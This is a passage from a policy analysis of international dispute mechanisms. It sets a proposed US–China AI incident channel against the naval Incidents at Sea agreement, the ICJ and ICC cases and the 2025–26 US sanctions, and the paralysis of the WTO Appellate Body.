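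Delegations from the two countries also met each year to review how the agreement was working. These meetings let naval officers discuss recent incidents without turning each one into a diplomatic dispute. No outside investigator examined the evidence, and nobody could impose a penalty. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s, probably because both navies still wanted to avoid collisions.

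The AI channel so far has neither agreed rules of conduct nor a regular review of incidents. AI incidents can also be harder to detect than naval ones. When two navy ships collide, both crews know it, and the governments that own the ships can discipline the captains. After an AI intrusion, the company that ran the agent may be the only one that knows, and it may take weeks to find out. The AI channel would therefore depend more than the naval one on each side's willingness to look for incidents and admit them.

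In an annual review, each government could compare the alerts it had received with the intrusions it had found on its own networks, then ask about any intrusion without a matching alert. This would not expose every concealed incident, but it would make concealing one riskier. Neither government would have to let inspectors into any laboratory.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of an international review body have reason to welcome the channel. To send alerts, both governments would need incident reports from companies, and staff who could interpret those reports. A review body would need both too. If the governments also exchange testing methods, they may find it easier to agree on common measurements later. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more.

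The channel could also make a review body less likely, because the United States can say that it is already managing the danger with the only other country that has major frontier developers and that nothing more is needed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The two governments can also keep alerts secret, while a review body would normally publish at least some findings.

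The naval precedent fits parts of both arguments. The practice spread when the Soviet Union later signed similar agreements with Britain, West Germany, France and other countries, but these were also bilateral, and the original agreement never led to an inspectorate. The AI channel is more likely to follow that path unless the two governments decide to include others.

Trump said in September that he would rather not go further and integrate with China because the United States is ahead in AI. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That overstated their agreement, because Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards.

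At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he sounded more open. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference he announced "joint guardrails". It seems he might accept limited rules agreed with Xi, but not rules from an international body.

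The American lead in AI is a better argument against shared standards or inspections than against warnings. The United States had the stronger navy in 1972 and still signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which did not limit how many ships it could build. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that continued American leadership was the best defence, because any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He was wrong about the source of attacks, since OpenAI's agents carried out the one on Hugging Face. China would have as much reason to want warnings from the United States as the United States would to want them from China.

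Other countries would benefit if the channel prevented a war between the two powers, but they have no assurance of receiving the warnings sent through it. Triolo's suggested trigger covers intrusions in "either country", so it would not apply if an American agent broke into an Australian health portal or a Chinese agent disabled a hospital in Kenya. Countries with close ties to Washington or Beijing might hear about such incidents privately if their partner chose to tell them.

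These countries also have no say over the threshold. If the United States and China decide that only major physical or economic damage counts, their companies may treat lesser intrusions elsewhere as not worth reporting. The two governments could send any affected country a copy of an alert without including it in the dialogue. Neither is known to have offered this.

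## The International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court

The AI incident channel with China would leave each government to judge its own conduct. In international courts, judges do this instead, and the United States has long experience with two such courts, both in The Hague. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States helped to create the ICJ and has won a case there, but it ended its general consent to be sued after Nicaragua used that consent to bring a case against it. It never joined the ICC, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole court.

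### The acceptance of 1946

States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction for a single case, or by signing a treaty that sends disputes about the treaty to the court. They can also declare that they accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes with any state that has made the same declaration.

The Senate approved a declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction on 2 August 1946 by 62 votes to 2, according to Wilcox's *The United States Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction*. President Harry Truman made the declaration twelve days later. It was to last five years and then continue until six months after the United States gave notice to end it.

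One of its reservations excluded disputes that were essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States. Senator Tom Connally added the words "as determined by the United States of America", although the Senate committee had considered and rejected the idea. The addition allowed the United States to declare a dispute domestic without review by the court. Lawyers call this a self-judging reservation.

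The United States invoked its reservation to the court's jurisdiction in the 1950s, when Switzerland sued over shares in a chemical company that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The court held the case inadmissible in 1959 because the Swiss company had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts. In *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, the British judge argued that a state which decides for itself when it is bound has not accepted an obligation, so the American declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction was void.

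The reservation also hurt American claims, because a state that the United States sued could invoke it too. Bulgaria did so when the United States sued over an airliner shot down in 1955, and the United States dropped the case. A government that joined an AI tribunal but reserved the right to decide what counted as national security would run the same risk. If the United States sued a state whose agents had broken into an American company, that state could call the matter one of national security and end the case.

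### Nicaragua sues

In early 1984 the United States was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had helped mine the country's harbours. Expecting a lawsuit, the United States notified the UN by letter on 6 April that its 1946 acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for two years, starting immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later. On 10 May the court ordered the United States, while the case was pending, to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines.

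The court ruled on its jurisdiction in November. The International Court of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), shows that the judges readily found the April letter could not override the six months' notice the United States had voluntarily promised in 1946.

The other American objection was stronger. Nicaragua had accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor in 1929, but the League of Nations files contained no record that it had completed the ratification. The United States argued that Nicaragua had therefore never accepted the same obligation and could not rely on the American declaration. The court rejected this argument by 11 votes to 5. It found that the 1929 declaration could still take effect, and did so when Nicaragua joined the UN. It also noted that official publications had for nearly 40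 years listed Nicaragua as bound. Most judges found a second basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Counting both bases, the court voted 15 to 1 that it had jurisdiction.

On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case. It had argued that an armed conflict was a matter for the UN Security Council. The court had replied that both bodies could deal with the same events, because the Council's functions were political and its own were legal. In September the judges heard five witnesses for Nicaragua, with no American lawyers present to question them. The following month President Ronald Reagan's administration gave notice that it was ending the 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The notice took effect in April 1986, and no later president has restored the declaration.

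The case continued after the United States withdrew. On 27 June 1986, by 12 votes to 3, the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim to have acted in collective self-defence and found that the United States had broken the law by training, arming and financing the contras. Another reservation from 1946, on disputes under treaties with many parties, prevented the court from applying the UN Charter. The judges instead applied customary international law, which binds states without a treaty and also forbids the use of force and intervention in another state's affairs.

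The court ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did, and in July and October 1986 the United States vetoed resolutions calling for compliance. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted for each resolution. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it has no power to enforce a judgment.

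Nicaragua filed its claim for reparations in March 1988, but the United States never paid. According to the International Court of Justice's overview, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought it.

The United States had a serious argument for walking out. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain and the United States then accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a small country could sue the United States over Central America while nobody could sue the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. An AI tribunal would be open to the same complaint if the United States joined and China did not. But US withdrawal made the imbalance worse for everyone else, and it was hard to present as a matter of principle because the United States had tolerated the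 imbalance for decades before it lost a ruling.

### The Tehran hostages

Five years before the walkout, the United States had been the claimant and Iran had refused to appear. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States went to the court at the end of that month. Within about two weeks, the judges unanimously ordered Iran to release the hostages. In their final judgment in May 1980, they found that Iran had violated its obligations to protect diplomats and owed reparations.

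Iran ignored both rulings. The remaining 52 hostages went home in January 1981, after Algeria mediated a settlement and while the United States held billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. The judgment probably helped isolate Iran, but the assets gave the United States more leverage. As part of the settlement, the two countries set up a claims tribunal, where American companies could sue Iran directly and collect from an account funded with some of the frozen assets. This is a useful precedent for an AI tribunal because the money to pay awards was set aside before the first ruling.

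The ICJ had jurisdiction in the hostage case under three agreements: two protocols on disputes about diplomats and consulates, and a friendship treaty with Iran. The United States has since left all three after other parties sued under them. It left the consular protocol in 2005, after losing a case to Mexico. In 2018 it left the diplomatic protocol, after the Palestinians sued over its embassy's move to Jerusalem. That year it also ended the treaty with Iran, after the court issued an interim order against some US sanctions. It still appeared in court to defend itself against Iran, so it has not boycotted every case since Nicaragua.

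### A ruling that Texas could ignore

Mexico's case, known as Avena, was about 51 of its nationals whom American states had sentenced to death. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell them promptly that they could contact their consulate. In March 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken this duty and must review the convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing.

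The United States accepted that the judgment bound it, and President George W. Bush ordered state courts to carry out the reviews. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, a convicted murderer. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that the ICJ's judgment, like the treaties behind it, had no force in American courts without a statute, and that the president could not give it that force on his own. Congress never passed such a statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, three weeks after the ICJ had ordered the United States to prevent it.

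Some officials acted on the ruling, including the governor of Oklahoma, who commuted the death sentence of one of the 51 men in 2004. But the Avena case shows that a ruling can go unenforced even when the president supports it. If a tribunal ordered the United States to make a developer in Texas shut down a dangerous model, a president who wanted to comply would need a statute giving the order force in domestic law, preferably one passed before the crisis. Without one, American judges could agree that the order was binding and still decline to enforce it.

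The democratic argument for the Supreme Court's approach is that if rulings from The Hague automatically overrode state law, foreign judges could change American criminal procedure without a vote in any legislature. The drawback is that the other party to the treaty cannot know whether state courts will honor an American promise.

### Opinions that need no consent

The ICJ can also give advisory opinions. The UN General Assembly may ask for one on any legal question, and agencies it has authorised may ask about questions within their own work. No state has to consent, and the United States has no veto in the Assembly, but advisory opinions are not binding.

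The climate opinion of 23 July 2025 is the most ambitious recent example. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, led the campaign for it, and the Assembly requested it without a vote in March 2023. Nearly 100 states took part in the hearings, including the United States, which argued that the climate treaties already set out what states had to do.

The judges also found unanimously that customary law requires states, including those outside the treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. They added that a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies. In the court's view, therefore, Trump's withdrawal from the climate treaties did not free the United States from all obligations.

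The Assembly could similarly ask whether a state must prevent AI systems developed on its territory from doing serious harm abroad. The judges could draw on the climate opinion and on a 1949 judgment that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. The word "knowingly" would matter in a case like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, because the US government presumably did not know in June 2026 that an OpenAI agent had entered it. The judges would have to decide whether due diligence also requires a government to make companies look for such intrusions and report them.

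An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would be the closest thing to an international ruling on frontier AI that governments could get without American consent. It would give national courts and negotiators a common statement of the law, though the United States could reject it. The opinion could also be less definite than its sponsors hoped. When the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the judges concluded in 1996 that they could not say whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake. They might be just as cautious about AI, where there is less law to interpret.

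### Signing and disowning the Rome Statute

The ICC can issue a warrant for an individual official or soldier, whereas the ICJ hears disputes between states. The United States voted against the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, but Bill Clinton signed it on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. He wanted to keep American influence over the court, but advised his successor not to send the treaty to the Senate until the United States was satisfied with its safeguards.

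A signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty while it is deciding whether to ratify. The Bush administration ended that duty for the Rome Statute in May 2002, when it wrote to the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature. In August Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which restricts cooperation with the International Criminal Court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detains.

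The administration also asked other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court, and about 100 agreed. It relied on a provision of the Rome Statute that bars the court from asking a member to hand someone over in breach of certain international agreements. European lawyers argued that this exception was meant for soldiers and officials sent abroad on duty, while the American agreements also cover private citizens.

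The United States made military aid to ICC members conditional on a promise not to surrender Americans to the court. Beth Van Schaack, a former US ambassador for criminal justice, writes in Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?* that the United States later dropped the condition as counterproductive. The agreements containing that promise remain in force. Governments that depend on American chips could come under similar pressure to promise not to surrender American engineers to an AI tribunal.

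US hostility to the ICC has had exceptions. In March 2005 the Security Council referred the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the court. The Bush administration abstained, which let the resolution pass, although Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, told Just Security that it "supported" the referral. In 2011 the United States voted for a similar referral of Libya. Both resolutions shielded personnel of other non-member states from ICC prosecution over their part in authorised operations in those countries.

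After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Senate resolution welcomed the ICC's investigations of Russia. One co-sponsor, Marco Rubio, now leads the campaign against the court as secretary of state (DW, 2026). The Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes with the ICC in 2023. But after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, he visited Alaska in August 2025 and left without being arrested, according to *Congress, the ICC, and Selective Engagement With International Justice* (2025). As a non-member, the United States had no duty under the Rome Statute to arrest him.

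### Jurisdiction over people from non-member states

The United States mainly objects that the International Criminal Court can try Americans although their country never joined. The court can do this if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. Afghanistan is a member, so the court could investigate American troops there. Israel is not a member, but Palestine became one in 2015, and the court has issued warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. The warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin has the same basis, because Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction, although Russia had not.

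The American argument against the ICC is based on consent. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, told ICC members in July 2025 that the United States expected them to respect its "sovereign decision" to reject the court's jurisdiction, and that it opposed any ICC action against allies that had not consented (Rubinstein 2025, *United States Statement*). A stronger version of the argument would be that soldiers and officials carry out their government's policy, so a court that tries them also judges a state that never agreed to be judged. Nema Milaninia, a former ICC trial lawyer who thinks the US campaign is a mistake, accepted in Just Security that such jurisdiction could raise real questions under international law.

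Defenders of the International Criminal Court answer that states have always been able to try foreigners for crimes on their own territory, and that members pass this power to the court. American prosecutors also charge foreigners. Eliav Lieblich of Tel Aviv University pointed out that if only a suspect's own country could consent to a trial, Ukraine could not indict a Russian soldier for crimes in Ukraine.

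This reply is convincing on territory but does not fully answer the American worry. Todd Buchwald, a former US ambassador, suggested that the danger was small, writing that the United States has "always been successful" in dealing with foreign courts' threats to pursue US personnel. But Washington can pressure a single government much more easily than an independent prosecutor, which may be why it fears the ICC more than foreign courts.

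The Rome Statute also offers protection through the principle of complementarity. The court must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating it, including a non-member, even if that state decides not to prosecute. The United States can therefore keep cases against Americans out of the court by genuinely investigating them itself. It would still object that foreign judges decide whether its investigation was genuine.

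### Sanctions on judges, then on the court

The first Trump administration sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor in 2020 over the Afghanistan investigation, and Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. The prosecutor's office then deprioritized the allegations against Americans and never charged any Americans. Milaninia sees this as evidence that sanctions do not work, because the change came after they had ended. Another possibility is that the office had learned how much difficulty such a case would bring.

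Trump signed a new sanctions order on 6 February 2025, after the ICC issued warrants for the Israeli leaders. The administration first sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and added four judges in June, as JURIST's *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials* (2025) reported. In December it sanctioned two more judges, from Georgia and Mongolia, for how they had decided a particular case. Rubio's statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025), cited their votes against an Israeli appeal three days earlier.

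On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the International Criminal Court "brick by brick, if necessary". The US State Department's *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court’s Threat* (2026) listed visa bans, more sanctions and greater scrutiny of countries that rely on American help while accepting the court's authority. In August the administration imposed sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. Nine of the court's 18 judges were then under sanctions.

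The United States extended its sanctions to the whole court on 9 October. In a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Temporary licences still permit some dealings with the court. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) reports that one of them allows certain payments, including members' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance, until 7 April 2027. Others cover software, telecommunications, pensions and detainees. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month period an ultimatum to the court's members.

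The sanctions had already disrupted the daily lives of the people sanctioned. Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) reports that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Banks outside the United States may refuse sanctioned customers for fear of losing access to the American financial system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

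The ICC has been preparing for the US sanctions to get worse. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended a contract with a French insurer and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Japan, its largest contributor, is paying its 2027 contribution early, which will cover nearly two months of spending, according to UA.News' *ICC president to seek support after US sanctions*. Diplomats hope to arrange by mid-February for a safe bank, possibly the European Central Bank, to handle the court's money. The sanctions have also delayed a project to give victims medical care by more than a year, because they led a partner organization to pull out.

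The International Criminal Court's members were due to hold their annual meeting at UN headquarters in New York, but had to move it because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some court officials, delegates and campaigners away. They met in The Hague from 30 November instead, for 8 days rather than 11, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026).

In the year before the meeting, seven countries announced that they would leave the court: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Tajikistan and Naoero (long known as Nauru). Human Rights Watch says that not all of these decisions can be linked to American pressure. Tajikistan had its own reasons, having twice failed to arrest Putin when he visited. Withdrawal takes a year, and the court still had 125 members at the time of the meeting.

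The sanctions have not stopped the International Criminal Court's judicial work. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on the first day of the meeting. Eight US allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, issued a joint statement supporting the court after the October sanctions, according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). In the United States, opponents of the sanctions have filed seven lawsuits.

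Some members are nevertheless considering concessions, and diplomats have discussed exempting sitting heads of state or limiting the court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-members. Either change would need the approval of two-thirds of the members and then ratification, and a vote is unlikely before December 2027, months after the main licence expires. An exemption for heads of state would benefit Putin as well as Netanyahu. At a November summit, the leaders of China and Russia joined the US president in expressing concern about state consent and the immunity of officials, and in declaring that the ICC and similar bodies should not abuse their jurisdiction.

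The court also has faults that the United States did not cause. Its members removed Khan in July 2026 for serious misconduct, and Milaninia, a supporter of the court, complains of inconsistent charging decisions and legal interpretations that go beyond the law. He thinks members might have reformed it with American help, but that no ally can now risk appearing to give in. Tom Dannenbaum of Stanford Law School is more hopeful, because he sees the American attack as a sign that the court matters. He wrote in Just Security that the court could almost never get custody of an American official, so a government that thought it irrelevant could ignore it.

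### Could the ICC be a model for an AI moratorium?

Some researchers want a treaty that would halt development of the most dangerous AI, for example by limiting the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Governments would need a way to enforce it against companies. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce argues that governments should study the ICC. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties mainly restrain governments, whereas private companies do most AI development. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on someone other than a state.

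Oscar Pearce of the Australian National University particularly recommends complementarity, which would let national authorities act first, and the Rome Statute's detailed rules on cooperation, which would help when a company's staff, offices and data centres are in different countries. He warns that without international oversight, a company could do forbidden work in a lax country and sell the results in a strict one.

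He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The ICC tries only human beings, its crimes are far more heinous than an oversized training run, and he thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He suggests borrowing from the ICC's design and history instead. But the article does not discuss American sanctions or jurisdiction over people from non-member states, the hardest tests for his proposal.

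The first difficulty is territory. If an American company broke a computing limit in a Texas data centre, the offence would take place entirely outside the members' territory, and a court built like the ICC would have no jurisdiction. In 2018 the ICC's judges stretched the territorial rule a little by accepting jurisdiction over the deportation of the Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. By analogy, an AI tribunal might claim jurisdiction when an AI agent in California breaks into a server in Canberra. But a moratorium is meant to stop dangerous models before they do harm, when there may be no effect on a member's territory to support jurisdiction. A court like this would work better for American companies' data centres in member countries.

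Complementarity also transfers less easily than Pearce suggests. Murder and torture are crimes almost everywhere, so the ICC can ask whether a country is genuinely investigating them. Training a large model is legal in the United States, so an American prosecutor would have no offence to investigate. The tribunal could either defer to a country with no such law or impose a rule that its legislature had never adopted. The principle could work well among members, provided each had first made it a domestic offence to breach the limit.

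The ICC's cooperation rules bind only members, and members sometimes break them, as Tajikistan did. Much of the evidence in an AI case would be training records held by American companies, and a US law like the 2002 act could forbid the companies to hand them over. Delay would be another problem. The Philippines sent Duterte to The Hague in March 2025, and his trial began 20 months later. A company could finish training a model and release it in less time, so an AI tribunal would need the power to order a halt within days and a government willing to carry out the order.

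Pearce's best suggestion is that AI researchers should learn from the court's political history. The events of 2025 and 2026 add a practical lesson, that the founders of a tribunal for frontier AI would have to secure computing power and a bank beyond the reach of US sanctions before it issued any summons. The ICC could replace its office software, but a tribunal that had to examine frontier models would probably need advanced chips, cloud computing and perhaps the models themselves. Most of these come from American companies, so sanctions could cut the tribunal off from all of them at once.

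## The World Trade Organization's appeals body

The United States attacked the International Criminal Court from outside, but it disabled the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body as a member, by refusing to agree to new judges. The WTO administers trade agreements among 166 members, and the Appellate Body heard appeals in their disputes from 1995. Since December 2019 it has had too few judges to hear appeals. American negotiators had pushed for binding rulings on trade, much as American governments supported the International Court of Justice before ending their general consent to its jurisdiction. The United States remains a WTO member and still defends cases there.

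### The steps of a trade dispute

Brazil is challenging two extra US duties, one of 25% on most Brazilian products and another of 12.5%. It first had to request consultations, which are private talks between the two governments, and these failed on 25 September 2026. On 24 November Brazil asked the WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, to set up a panel, normally three trade experts. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A respondent can block a panel this way only once. If Brazil asks again, the members must set up the panel unless all of them, including Brazil, agree not to.

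In the original design, either side could appeal the panel's report on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven judges heard the appeal, and the members adopted the result unless all of them, including the winner, objected. The loser had a reasonable time to change its policy. If it did not, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising duties on the loser's goods by an amount that matched the harm. The members could refuse permission only unanimously, though arbitrators could settle the amount.

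The WTO cannot strike down a national law, so retaliation is the only penalty. Members still authorise retaliation when a ruling becomes final. In late 2025 they allowed the EU to retaliate against US duties on Spanish olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. The United States had not appealed the original ruling.

### Why the United States wanted binding rulings

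Before 1995 a losing government could block the adoption of a panel report by withholding its consent. The European Community did this in the 1980s with several rulings that favoured American farm exporters. Congress responded in a 1988 trade law by telling American negotiators to seek a more effective system. The United States was also punishing foreign trade practices on its own authority under Section 301 of its Trade Act, the same law behind the duties on Brazil. Other governments accepted binding rulings partly because they hoped to end this practice. The Appellate Body was meant to protect losing governments from bad reports, since they would no longer be able to block them.

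Some senators were already worried about sovereignty in 1994, when Bob Dole proposed a commission of American judges to review WTO rulings against the United States. If the commission found three cases of overreach within five years, Congress could vote on leaving the WTO. Congress never created the commission, but it did pass a law preventing WTO agreements from overriding American statutes.

The United States has brought about 125 complaints and faced more than 160, both more than any other member. It has won most of the cases it brought and lost most of those brought against it. This pattern is poor evidence of bias. It is common among WTO members because governments seldom bring weak cases. The United States won its largest victory in October 2019, when arbitrators allowed it to impose duties on $7.5 billion of European goods a year over subsidies to Airbus. The Appellate Body stopped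 working two months later.

### How one member emptied the court

WTO rules require members to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body "as they arise". But the members appoint judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment by objecting. Judges serve four-year terms and need a new decision by the members to serve a second.

| Decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | The respondent, but only once |
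| Choosing the panel's experts | Nobody, because the WTO's director-general chooses them if the parties cannot agree |
| Adopting a ruling | Only all the members together |
| Authorising retaliation | Only all the members together |
| Appointing an appeals judge | Any single member |

American objections to individual judges began before Trump. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration blocked every appointment. Bhatia (2018), who then chaired the Appellate Body, said that two judges' terms had expired in 2017 and a third had resigned, leaving three of the seven seats empty.

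A fourth seat became vacant in September 2018. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge when an appeal requires three, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) explains. The last judge left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the seats, and the United States refused again.

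The other WTO members never tried to outvote the United States, though some trade lawyers thought they could. The WTO's founding agreement generally allows a vote when consensus fails, but the dispute rules require the Dispute Settlement Body to decide by consensus. A vote elsewhere in the organization would therefore have been open to legal challenge, and it might have led the United States to leave.

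### The American complaints and the replies

The United States argues that the judges made law. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) says that limits on the judges' role keep the country from becoming subject to rules Congress has not approved. In October 2026 American officials listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Japan's trade ministry records five specific US complaints: missed deadlines, judges who stayed on after their terms, opinions on unnecessary issues, review of domestic law, and treating past rulings as precedent.

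The complaint about deadlines is the easiest to prove. The judges were supposed to decide an appeal within 90 days, but one appeal in the Airbus dispute took 19 months. The body's defenders say that appeals had become larger and more complicated, and that the blockade left fewer judges to hear them. The blockade explains some of the later delays but not those before 2017.

The Appellate Body's own procedures let judges stay on after their terms ended to finish appeals they had already begun. Many courts allow this, since replacing a judge halfway through can mean starting again. The United States objected that only the WTO's members, who appoint the judges, could extend their service. The members could have settled the disagreement by adopting a short rule.

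In 2008 the Appellate Body said that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The United States had a textual argument against this, because the founding agreement gives the members the power to adopt binding interpretations, by a three-quarters majority. The counterargument is that traders and governments need the same words to mean the same thing from one case to the next. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels have continued to treat the Appellate Body's case law as implicitly authoritative, although the blockade has left the body unable to reverse them. Panels apparently follow precedent because it is useful.

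The rulings that angered American officials most concerned anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on goods that foreign companies sell there for less than at home. Suppose a company exports one machine for $10 less than its home price and another for $10 more. On average it is not dumping. Under a method called zeroing, American officials would count the second difference as zero, which gives an average difference of $5 and justifies a duty. The judges repeatedly ruled against zeroing because WTO rules require a fair comparison. The United States answered that the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading of the text when more than one is permissible.

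In April 2019 a panel hearing a Canadian complaint departed from the Appellate Body's rulings and accepted a form of zeroing, which suggests that the American reading was at least arguable. *이러려고 7년을 막았나*, a South Korean news analysis by 도, gives a more sceptical account of US motives. It says that the appeal rulings limited the duties the United States uses to protect its industries, and that blocking appointments gives it leverage to regain the freedom to impose them.

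A WTO ruling does not change American law, so the sovereignty argument is weaker than it sounds. In the same April 2026 statements, the United States reported that it had still not fully complied with a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel. It said it would confer with Congress, as it has said in similar reports for years. Congress has been free not to act. But retaliation can make inaction expensive for American exporters, which puts pressure on legislators.

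In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles to address the American complaints. They would have required judges to respect the 90-day limit and prevented their rulings from being binding precedents. The United States rejected the principles. American officials asked why judges who had ignored the existing rules would obey a restatement of them. That is a fair question, but it leaves the other members few reforms to offer.

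### Appeals that nobody can hear

In March 2018 Trump imposed duties of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained to the WTO. The United States relied on an exception for security measures that a government "considers necessary", and argued that each government could decide for itself when the exception applied. This argument resembles the reservation Senator Connally added to US acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

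The panels ruled against the United States in all four cases in December 2022. The part of the exception at issue covers only a time of war or "other emergency in international relations", and the panels held that they could decide whether one existed and found that none did. The Biden administration appealed in January 2023. Members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is over, and there were no judges to hear these appeals, so the cases stopped there. The four complainants never obtained permission to retaliate. The duties continued, and Trump raised them to 50% for most countries in June 2025.

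American officials argued that trade experts should not second-guess a government's judgement of its own security. Few governments would be comfortable with a panel examining their intelligence about a military threat. But if a government can escape review by calling any tariff a security measure, its promise to limit tariffs does little to constrain it.

Lawyers call this practice appealing "into the void", and the United States has done it under presidents of both parties. In October 2020 it appealed a ruling against its tariffs on Chinese goods (Stewart 2020, *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020*). On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate law, that favoured American-made components. The United States appealed that ruling too, while blocking appointments for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals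 to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, sees a contradiction between such conduct and demands for stricter rules on other countries' subsidies.

Other governments also appeal panel rulings to the appeals body, which cannot hear them because the United States has blocked appointments to it. China and Türkiye answered the American steel duties with duties of their own, and the United States won panel rulings against both. Both appealed, so the American block on appointments has kept those rulings from taking effect.

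An encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*, reports that 32 panel rulings had been appealed into the void by April 2025. The United States had brought two of the cases and was the respondent in 11. It was on neither side of the other 19, so most of the affected disputes were between other members. The ruling in the Inflation Reduction Act case has since been appealed into the void as well.

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the dispute system is not functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, or about eight a year, compared with roughly 24 a year over the WTO's first quarter-century. Members filed 13 cases in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform,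 annual report says* (2026), so use of the system is recovering but still low.

Many cases end without an appeal. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted panel reports in five disputes and the parties resolved eight others, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. A losing government can still accept a panel's ruling to keep a good relationship with the other side. But the winner can no longer count on that acceptance, which also weakens its position in settlement talks.

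### Frozen fries and the substitute court

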